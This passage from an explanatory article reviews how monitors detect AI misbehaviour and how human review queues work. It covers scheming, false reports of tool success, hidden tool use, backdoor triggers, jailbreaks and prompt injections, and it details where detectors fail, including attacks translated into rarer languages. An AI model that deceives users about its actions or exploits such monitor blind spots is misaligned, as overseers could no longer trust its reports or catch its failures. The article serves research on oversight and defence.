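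Failures that lie off the line seem easier for a distance detector to catch, but still not easy. The MOOD researchers suggest that the guard model's representations lose distinctions that its training did not require, as image classifiers' representations can. Training a guard model on chat does little to make it represent whether a program checks its inputs.

A more general representation didn't help much either. When the researchers measured distances in the original Gemma model instead of the guard model, also at the last token, the published average rose only from 38.8% to 39.4%. The original model may well represent code in more detail, but differences in the few relevant directions can be hard to detect in a distance that adds up all directions.

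Perplexity has a different weakness. It averages over the whole conversation, so it works best when many tokens are unusual, as in a sycophantic answer full of praise. A lie about a failed tool may take up only one ordinary sentence at the end of a long exchange. For example, "Your playlist is ready" is a predictable sentence for an assistant to write, and only the error message before it shows that it is false.

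### Training on other failures instead

A developer could also train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. The MOOD researchers trained Gemma 2 9B guard models on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested each model on the one left out. Detection of scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, and detection of hidden tool use from 2.8% to 40.7%. Averaged over the seven failures, these guard models caught 51.8%, against 39.2% for the best monitor in the table.

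The comparison somewhat favours the extra training because the test sets resemble one another, so learning about one kind of tool deception helps with the other. To account for this, the researchers also trained a separate guard model for each added failure and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. A single model trained on all the data did much better than these separate models on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most other failures. Detection of insecure code stayed at 1.9%. The researchers conclude that diverse training data can't be relied on alone, which seems right, but distance can't be relied on alone either.

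Another approach is to describe signs of misbehaviour in advance and train a detector for each. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* defines 18 such signs and trains linear classifiers to recognise them in a model's representations. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike their training conversations, with few false alarms on harmless conversations. This is a different task from MOOD, so the figures aren't comparable. People still had to think of the 18 signs, though a sign can be broader than any particular failure.

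### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD includes one test of harmless but unfamiliar conversations, using 500 safe ones machine-translated into Swahili. The table shows how often each Gemma 2 9B monitor flagged them. Every threshold still allowed 1% false alarms on familiar conversations.

| Monitor | Published average detection | Swahili false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
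| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A monitor with an advertised false-alarm rate of 1% therefore flagged almost every Swahili speaker's conversation. If 5% of a service's conversations were in Swahili and the rest were familiar and safe, the overall false-alarm rate would be 5.9%, and Swahili speakers would receive more than four in five of the flags.

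The guard model would score zero even if it accepted everything in Swahili, including harmful requests. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so we can't use it to check whether the model separates safe requests from harmful ones in that language.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference set reduced the false alarms to 7.6%. It may seem odd that 20 examples could matter among tens of thousands, but the covariance matrix makes this possible. Suppose that translation into Swahili shifts every conversation's representation by the same amount, at a Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the reference centre. If $m$ Swahili examples join $n$ others, and $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the squared distance due to the shift falls from $d^2$ to about

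$$\frac{d^2}{1+(m/n)\,d^2}$$

When $d=100$, adding 20 Swahili conversations to 40,000 reference conversations reduces the squared distance from 10,000 to about 1,667. The new examples barely move the centre, but they add a lot of variance in a direction that had almost none. However large the original shift was, it can now contribute at most $n/m$, or 2,000, to the squared distance.

The calculation also suggests that the repair makes the detector less sensitive to everything that shifts in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. The average detection rate stayed at 44.8% after the repair, but none of the failures used to measure it were in Swahili. A developer should test for this side effect before using the repair, especially since attackers already translate harmful requests into less common languages to disguise them.

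The MOOD researchers present the result as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they verify that the conversations are harmless. That is plausible for a large, recognisable group such as speakers of one language. Someone still has to notice the group, find a person who can read the conversations, and confirm that they are safe. Swahili is also an unusually easy case because one property explains nearly all the flags. If a hundred users each did something different and harmless, the detector would have no common shift to learn.

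The test covers only one kind of harmless novelty. MOOD has no harmless requests written in code to compare with its jailbreaks, and no honest reports of tool errors to compare with its deceptive ones. Some of the gain on jailbreaks might therefore come from detectors flagging an unusual format, in which case they would also flag harmless users who write that way.

Where such users are common, perplexity looks like the better choice, because it gave most of the improvement with far fewer Swahili false alarms. The researchers got even fewer by asking an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable and combining its answer with the guard model's score. This method's detection rate averaged 41.2%, and it flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

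### Thresholds on real users' prompts

Ordinary English prompts can cause the same problem if they differ from the ones a developer used to set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. One detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the reference prompts by closeness to the new prompt and counts how many malicious ones rank ahead of the nearest harmless ones.

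With its threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model. A linear classifier trained on the same reference prompts flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts with Llama 2, so the high false-alarm rate isn't specific to distance detectors.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target. It also revealed attacks that the detectors mostly missed despite a high AUROC. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed the reference prompts, they found that improving detection of one kind of attack could worsen detection of another. Adding the 20 Swahili examples caused no such decline in MOOD's tests, but a developer can't assume that other additions to a reference set won't.

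### Models with two ways of answering

The text of a conversation may look normal even when the model reaches its answer in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to flag such cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels two pictures "airplane" through different computations. It labels the first that way because the picture contains an airplane, and the second because someone has added a small checkerboard pattern. The pattern triggers a *backdoor*, a behaviour that someone has hidden in the model during training.

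Researchers can't easily collect natural examples of misaligned behaviour in language models, so they create artificial ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears. In one task, the model judges whether an addition sum is right. For Bob, it should accept a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high.

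The detector's reference set contained only Alice's easy questions, because people can check those answers. At each layer, a linear classifier used the model's representation to estimate whether the right answer was yes or no. Each question's estimates formed a vector, and the detector measured that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the reference set. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so difficulty alone couldn't separate the two.

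The best classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over 11 tasks. One of them reached at least 0.99 on the eight tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

These scores don't show whether a threshold set on easy questions would work on hard ones, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose easy questions have distances from 1 to 3, Alice's hard questions from 6 to 8, and Bob's hard questions from 9 to 11. The AUROC between the two hard groups is a perfect 1, but any threshold between 3 and 6 flags every question in both groups. Overseers most need help with hard questions, which may all look unfamiliar, as Swahili did.

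### More names

Every reference prompt contained "Alice", so the detectors could have reached their near-perfect scores by responding to the absence of that name, without picking up any difference in how the model answered.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for Bob's mistakes. The reference set used four names from the first group. The test used 12 other names from each group, so every name in it was new to the detector.

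With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance between its representations, detection improved only on modular addition, and in many cases it became much worse. Part of the earlier success therefore probably came from the names.

Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROCs for some of the tasks, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
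|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Some of the low scores have causes other than the detectors. Llama never learned to answer science questions differently for the two groups of names, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. The science and population tasks also had a flaw. In the science task, the right answer was nearly always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. But Llama did learn Bob's mistakes about populations and sentiment, and detection on those tasks was still close to guessing.

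EleutherAI, which ran both studies, called the results "discouraging" in its *MAD research update 2*. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it.

Changing the distance formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method, and at 0.99 with a count of sparse-autoencoder features absent from the reference set. Scores based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the distances didn't help.

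Detectors did better when they could also learn from unlabelled test examples. The best average rose from 0.852 to 0.936 for Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.791 for Llama. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* calls this the "offline" setting. It suits a team searching old records for strange behaviour, but it can't help the first time a failure occurs.

A flag in these experiments also doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better when the right answer and Bob's answer were the same (0.828) than when they differed (0.790). Mechanistic anomaly detection should flag a bad method even when the answer is right, since the same method can fail on the next question. But a reviewer who checked only the answers would dismiss many of these flags as false alarms.

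The modular addition result is harder to defend. Mistral failed to learn different behaviour for the two groups of names, yet the detectors' average AUROC on that task was 0.878. The detectors must have been responding to some other difference between the prompts.

### Can trusted examples explain the answer?

Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to the model's weights, rather than measuring distances between representations. They record how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and the loss on a new input, treating the model's own answer to the new input as correct. If the model handles the new input with the same computation it uses for the trusted examples, the losses should tend to rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model used a different mechanism for the new input.

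For backdoors in language models, this approach gave AUROCs of at least 0.98 across several types of trigger. For image models, its effectiveness rating on a standard benchmark averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It seems promising because it tests more directly whether two inputs depend on the same parts of the model. But it requires evaluating many altered copies of the model, and most of the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted. A mechanism that develops gradually in ordinary training may share more of its weights with normal behaviour, which would make it harder to distinguish.

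### Changes from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, return to distances but apply them to the changes between layers. Their detector works as follows:

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's representation from the next layer's.
2. Measure how unusual each change is compared with the same change on 200 trusted prompts.
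3. Combine the results for all the layers into one Mahalanobis distance.
4. Flag the prompt if this distance exceeds a threshold meant to accept 90% of trusted prompts.

On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the detector flagged 92% to 100% of one kind of role-play jailbreak and 62% to 100% of a softer kind. It also flagged every prompt injection that added a new text instruction to an email or a programming question. The comparison prompts were the same emails and questions without the instruction, which is a stronger test than comparing unrelated prompts. However, the examples in the paper put the added text under a heading that labels it as an instruction to the assistant, and that heading alone might be unfamiliar enough to trigger the detector.

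Injected code was harder to detect when the original text also contained code. For programming questions, the detector caught 43% of these injections with Llama 3 and 88% to 100% with the other models. In emails, where code is out of place, it caught every injection.

The detector raised too many false alarms, flagging 13% to 22% of trusted prompts in the jailbreak tests against a target of 10%. The 200 trusted prompts also have to come from the kind of work the model will do, because a general set of instructions did not work for emails or programming questions. MOOD's monitors used a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a threshold that strict would depend on the two or three most unusual of the 200 prompts. The evidence therefore supports using the method to detect crude attacks in a narrow application, but gives little indication of whether it could monitor a general chatbot.

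The detector also classifies each request before the model has written anything. It flagged between 27% and 92% of plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak, although a well-trained model may refuse them. Like an energy score computed from the prompt alone, it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. When Min and colleagues used the score to find wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580.

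In the paper's backdoor tests, the method usually stopped nearly all the prompts that contained a trigger, but for one backdoor on each of two models, about 77% of them got through. Those models had begun to produce the backdoor's output on ordinary prompts as well, so prompts with and without the trigger looked much the same internally, which would affect any detector of this kind. The paper leaves these two cases out of its main averages because they break the assumption that the model behaves normally without a trigger. An overseer would first have to check that assumption by reading the model's answers to the trusted prompts.

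## What happens when flagged inputs go to human reviewers?

Every input that scores above a detector's threshold goes to reviewers, who have time to check only some inputs. The share of flagged inputs worth reviewing depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, as well as on how good the detector is.

### A queue of 5,275 flags

Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs and 0.5% of them are unfamiliar. The detector flags 5% of the familiar inputs and misses 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The table compares this service with one where 10% of the inputs are unfamiliar.

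| | 0.5% unfamiliar | 10% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs flagged | 300 | 6,000 |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 200 | 4,000 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 4,975 | 4,500 |
| Total flags | 5,275 | 10,500 |
| Share of flags that are unfamiliar | 5.7% | 57.1% |

In the first case, reviewers read almost 18 flags for each unfamiliar input they find. In the second, more than half the flags are genuine, even with the same detector. A flag multiplies the odds that an input is unfamiliar by 12, the 60% detection rate divided by the 5% false-alarm rate. Odds of 1 to 199 become 12 to 199, and odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9. For half the flags to be genuine when 0.5% of inputs are unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3% with no increase in misses.

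The 200 missed inputs are hard to find afterwards because they are among the 94,725 that the detector accepted. A random sample of 1,000 accepted inputs would contain about two of them. A team that reviews only flagged inputs therefore never learns the detector's miss rate. To measure it, the team would need to review very large samples of accepted inputs or plant unfamiliar inputs itself.

Reviewers can also be less likely to flag a given case when real problems are rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read 758 exams, half of which showed cancer. They flagged 84% of the patients with cancer and 33% of the healthy ones. When the same exams were first read in a screening programme, where cancer was much rarer, radiologists flagged 64% of the patients with cancer and 4% of the healthy ones. People reviewing a queue in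 which 94% of the flags are false alarms may similarly become less inclined to see a problem, so an experiment with many unfamiliar inputs could overstate the share reviewers would catch in practice.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Some of the 4,975 false alarms may still deserve a review, because the model can mislabel familiar inputs too. Chow's rule, which the researcher C. K. Chow published in 1970, compares the cost of a review with the cost of the error it might prevent. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, and a reviewer would always get it right, the system should ask for a review when

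$$p>\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If a review costs $2, an error costs $100 and reviewers are always right, any answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong should go to a reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong 10% of the time, a reviewed answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a review is worth its cost only when the original answer's chance of being wrong is above 12%.

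The same rule can cover unfamiliar inputs. Let $u$ be the probability that an input belongs to a class the model has no label for, and $r$ the probability that the answer is wrong if it doesn't. Then

$$p=u+(1-u)\,r$$

An input with $u=0.01$ and $r=0.30$ has a 30.7% chance of a wrong answer, and so does one with $u=0.30$ and $r=0.01$. They belong equally high in the queue, but the first is probably a hard case of a known class and the second may be something new. One type of mistake may also matter more than the other, and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes a parameter that sets how much weight each type gets.

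Estimating $u$ is the difficult part. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{u}{1-u}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the ratio of the two densities is the best possible score for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A distance from the prototypes can at most indicate the denominator. The numerator depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and so does $\pi$, so an operator usually can't turn a distance into a trustworthy probability.

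### Risk and coverage

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when a score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or asks a person. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Of the ten pictures in the first section's table, the fox, the wolf, the airplane and the teapot must get wrong labels. Suppose the model also calls the sleeping cat a dog. If it answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 50%. If it answers only the six pictures with distances below 7, it gets the fox and the sleeping cat wrong, so coverage is 60% and risk is 33%. Answering only the closest four lowers the risk to 25%, but answering only the closest three raises it to 33%, because the sleeping cat is one of them. Its distance is only 3, so a threshold strict enough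 to exclude it would also exclude pictures the model labels correctly.

Averaging the risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the curve, where lower is better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends this area as the main measure because it reflects the errors that get past the filter. An operator who already knows how many inputs reviewers can handle should instead use the risk at the corresponding coverage.

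### Finding errors is a different task

Suppose the model in the base-rate example mislabels 6% of familiar inputs, or 5,970 of them. If distance is unrelated to those errors, the queue contains about 300 of them, and reviewers never see the other 5,670.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) distinguishes detecting unfamiliar inputs from selecting inputs for review by how each task groups the model's errors on familiar inputs. A detector groups these errors with correct answers, but a reviewer's queue should group them with unfamiliar inputs.

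Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax with Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the areas under the risk-coverage curve for both methods as percentages, with CIFAR-100 as the known data.

| Test pictures | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 with noise, blur and other corruption | 6.9% | 8.3% |
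| New members of known groups, such as a new kind of fish | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10 as unknown classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet as unknown classes | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers as unknown classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance was better than softmax on two of the three sets of unknown classes and worse everywhere else. It did especially badly on new members of known groups, probably because many of them looked unfamiliar even though the model could still label them correctly. None of the methods tested beat softmax across the whole range. Jaeger and colleagues used the plain Mahalanobis detector, without the unit-length scaling that Müller and Hein later proposed, which might narrow the gap.

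They also found that very confident softmax probabilities can round to exactly 1 at the usual 32-bit precision, which leaves many inputs tied in a queue ranked by softmax. On CIFAR-10, these ties lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859 for separating the transformer's right answers from its wrong ones. Computing the probabilities at 64-bit precision solved the problem.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on several tasks, including detecting unfamiliar inputs and finding answers with high *regret*, meaning the model does much worse than the best possible predictor would. Regret matters for a review queue because some inputs are ambiguous for everyone. If fifty people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", a reviewer probably can't settle it either. The researchers estimated regret using CIFAR-10 pictures with about fifty human labels each.

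On those pictures, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near unfamiliar inputs and 0.04 for far ones. A method's place on an unfamiliar-input leaderboard therefore barely predicts how well it finds avoidable errors there. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, when models estimated people's ages from photographs. On both datasets, ranking the methods by how well they reduced ordinary risk gave nearly the same order as ranking them by regret, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.92.

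### Two scores and two thresholds

A system can combine a score that finds unfamiliar inputs with one that finds doubtful answers. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if the input's familiarity score and the softmax probability each pass a separate threshold. They tested this on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, counting every accepted unfamiliar picture as an error. The table shows the resulting areas under the risk-coverage curve, again as percentages.

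| Known data and type of unfamiliar input | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 20.3% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 36.8% | 46.5% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, near | 24.1% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet, far | 9.8% | 9.9% | 7.7% |

Mahalanobis distance is never better than softmax alone, but adding it to softmax helps on ImageNet. The last column shows a best case, because it uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test pictures at each level of coverage. This combination can't do worse than softmax alone, since the distance threshold can always be set loose enough to accept everything.

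A more realistic test used thresholds chosen in advance, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, and applied them to handwritten digits. Combining softmax with ReAct, an energy-based score, gave an F1 score of 0.260, compared with 0.244 for softmax alone. F1 rewards accepting many right answers and few wrong ones. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the combination would have reached 0.319. The best softmax threshold for the digits was 0.371, far below the 0.927 chosen in advance. Combining the scores still seems better than using softmax alone, but an operator should expect only part of the published gain.

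### What conformal calibration guarantees

Developers usually set the threshold on familiar inputs that they held out from training. *Conformal calibration* is a way to do this with a guarantee. To limit false alarms to a rate $\alpha$, the developer computes the scores of $n$ held-out inputs, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

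as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 inputs and $\alpha=5\%$, that is the 950th score. A new familiar input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only 50 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The argument doesn't require the representations to be Gaussian, or the distance to be a good detector.

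The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 held-out inputs, the long-run false-alarm rate of a given threshold will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The 5% is also an average over familiar inputs, so one group of inputs can get many more false alarms than another.

Conformal calibration limits how often a detector flags familiar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar ones. If the limit is 5%, a detector that scored inputs at random would meet it and catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses conformal thresholds to raise alarms when a robot's task is failing, and it measures detection separately. Anyone who uses such a threshold for unfamiliar inputs has to do the same.

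A developer can reduce misses by calibrating on some unfamiliar inputs as well, but this can greatly lengthen the review queue. For ODIN, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose the threshold at which false alarms and misses were equally common with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Compared with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, this reduced the share of house numbers missed from 51% to 17% but raised the false-alarm rate to 19.6%. If 500 of 100,000 inputs were house numbers, reviewers would receive about 170 more of them and about 14,500 more false alarms, or 85 for each extra house number.

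*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found a similar trade-off. None of sixteen methods rejected all the unfamiliar inputs when thresholds were meant to accept 99% of familiar ones. When the target was lowered to 70%, eleven methods rejected more than 99% of the unfamiliar inputs in the tests on handwritten digits and house numbers. But a 70% target would send about 30% of familiar inputs to reviewers, and few organisations could review that many.

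### When familiar inputs change

The guarantee also holds only if new familiar inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 5%. If a hospital replaces a scanner and every score rises by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 12.6%. In the base-rate example, false alarms would rise from 4,975 to about 12,500, even though the patients and their diseases are the same. Retraining the model can have a similar effect because it changes the representations used to compute the distances.

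Guarantees about errors fail in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds on held-out CIFAR-100 pictures so that, with high probability, no more than 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The limit held on new pictures from the same source but failed when they corrupted the pictures, and thresholds with a smaller safety margin failed sooner. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) designed scores for inputs whose appearance has changed, and report that these scores consistently beat existing ones. A better score puts more of the errors at the top of the queue, but the operator still has to reset the threshold when the inputs change.

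An operator can watch for drift by tracking the share of inputs that the detector flags each day. A sudden rise could come from a new scanner or a real increase in unfamiliar cases, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which. The share would not rise if a change made inputs look more familiar to the detector, as a covered lens does with some Mahalanobis detectors.

### Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you"

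Calculations like Chow's usually assume that a reviewer given a case by the model decides as well as one working alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians chose treatments for patients who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them.

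Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions (and a few right ones) with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions that the system would withhold.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
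|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown may also have drawn attention away from the withheld ones. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the two groups differed in other ways.

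People can also do better when they know the model has deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether wildlife-camera pictures contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 pictures on which a model had deferred, with or without a notice of the deferral, and with or without the model's guess. Accuracy was 58.4% with neither and 61.9% with only the notice, perhaps because people looked harder at pictures they expected to be difficult.

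Showing the model's guess made people less accurate on average. When the guess was wrong and appeared without a notice, accuracy fell to 41.9%, compared with 50.6% for the other three displays on the same pictures. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same pictures, so reviewers were least able to judge for themselves when the model was likely to be wrong.

The study also shows that people's accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor basis for planning reviews of deferred ones. Individual volunteers had labelled 96.1% of pictures correctly in the larger collection, compared with roughly 60% for the deferred pictures, though the participants were different people and the 80 pictures deliberately included many that the model got wrong. Still, Bondi and colleagues estimated that deferral could cut review time from 302 hours a month to at most three, because people would review only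 the 1% of pictures on which the model deferred.

In both experiments, the system deferred because an answer was wrong or uncertain, and people weren't told that an input was unlike the training data. Direct evidence about such warnings seems scarce. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared people's decisions on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The gap in accuracy between people with AI help and the AI alone was smaller on the unfamiliar cases, which suggests that people have more to contribute there. But the study compared kinds of case, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a warning.

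Studies of medical uncertainty displays leave the same gap. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* notes that its measure of certainty doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked outlines a model had drawn on spinal scans. Displaying the model's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 seconds to 39. Trust and speed alone can't show whether physicians also became quicker to accept wrong outlines, which would make those gains harmful.

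### Does showing the nearest prototype help?

Along with the distance, the system can show the reviewer the training example that an input most resembles, so that the reviewer can judge whether the resemblance is real. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, counts only two user studies of prototype explanations. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert, and in the other, clinicians used the explanations to make decisions.

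That study is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025). Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each image with parts of training images.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
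|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions clearly helped. The further improvement with explanations was small enough to be due to chance, and practice could also have contributed because that stage always came last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

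The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who said the explanations helped tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would benefit. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence but did not significantly change their trust in the model or how appropriately they relied on it.

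An explanation that satisfies an expert may not be correct. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found prototype explanations satisfying for 89% of the breast masses that the model classified as malignant, but only 50% of those it classified as benign. *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends checking separately whether a prototype responds to the region it highlights and whether the prototype affects the prediction, and found no study that had done both.

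None of these studies tested prototypes on unfamiliar inputs, where they seem most likely to mislead. Every input has a nearest prototype, even if it resembles none of them. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a radiology model mistook an apple in a synthetic X-ray for a breast prosthesis and kept to that reading with high confidence when challenged. Showing reviewers a real prosthesis beside the apple could make the mistake more convincing. It would also reveal the model's guess, and seeing the model's guess made people less accurate in the wildlife experiment. A safer display might first show reviewers that the input is farther from every prototype than 99% of familiar inputs, and show the nearest example only after they have made a judgment. Researchers could test that design by randomly assigning reviewers to different displays and including unfamiliar inputs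 at a realistic rate.
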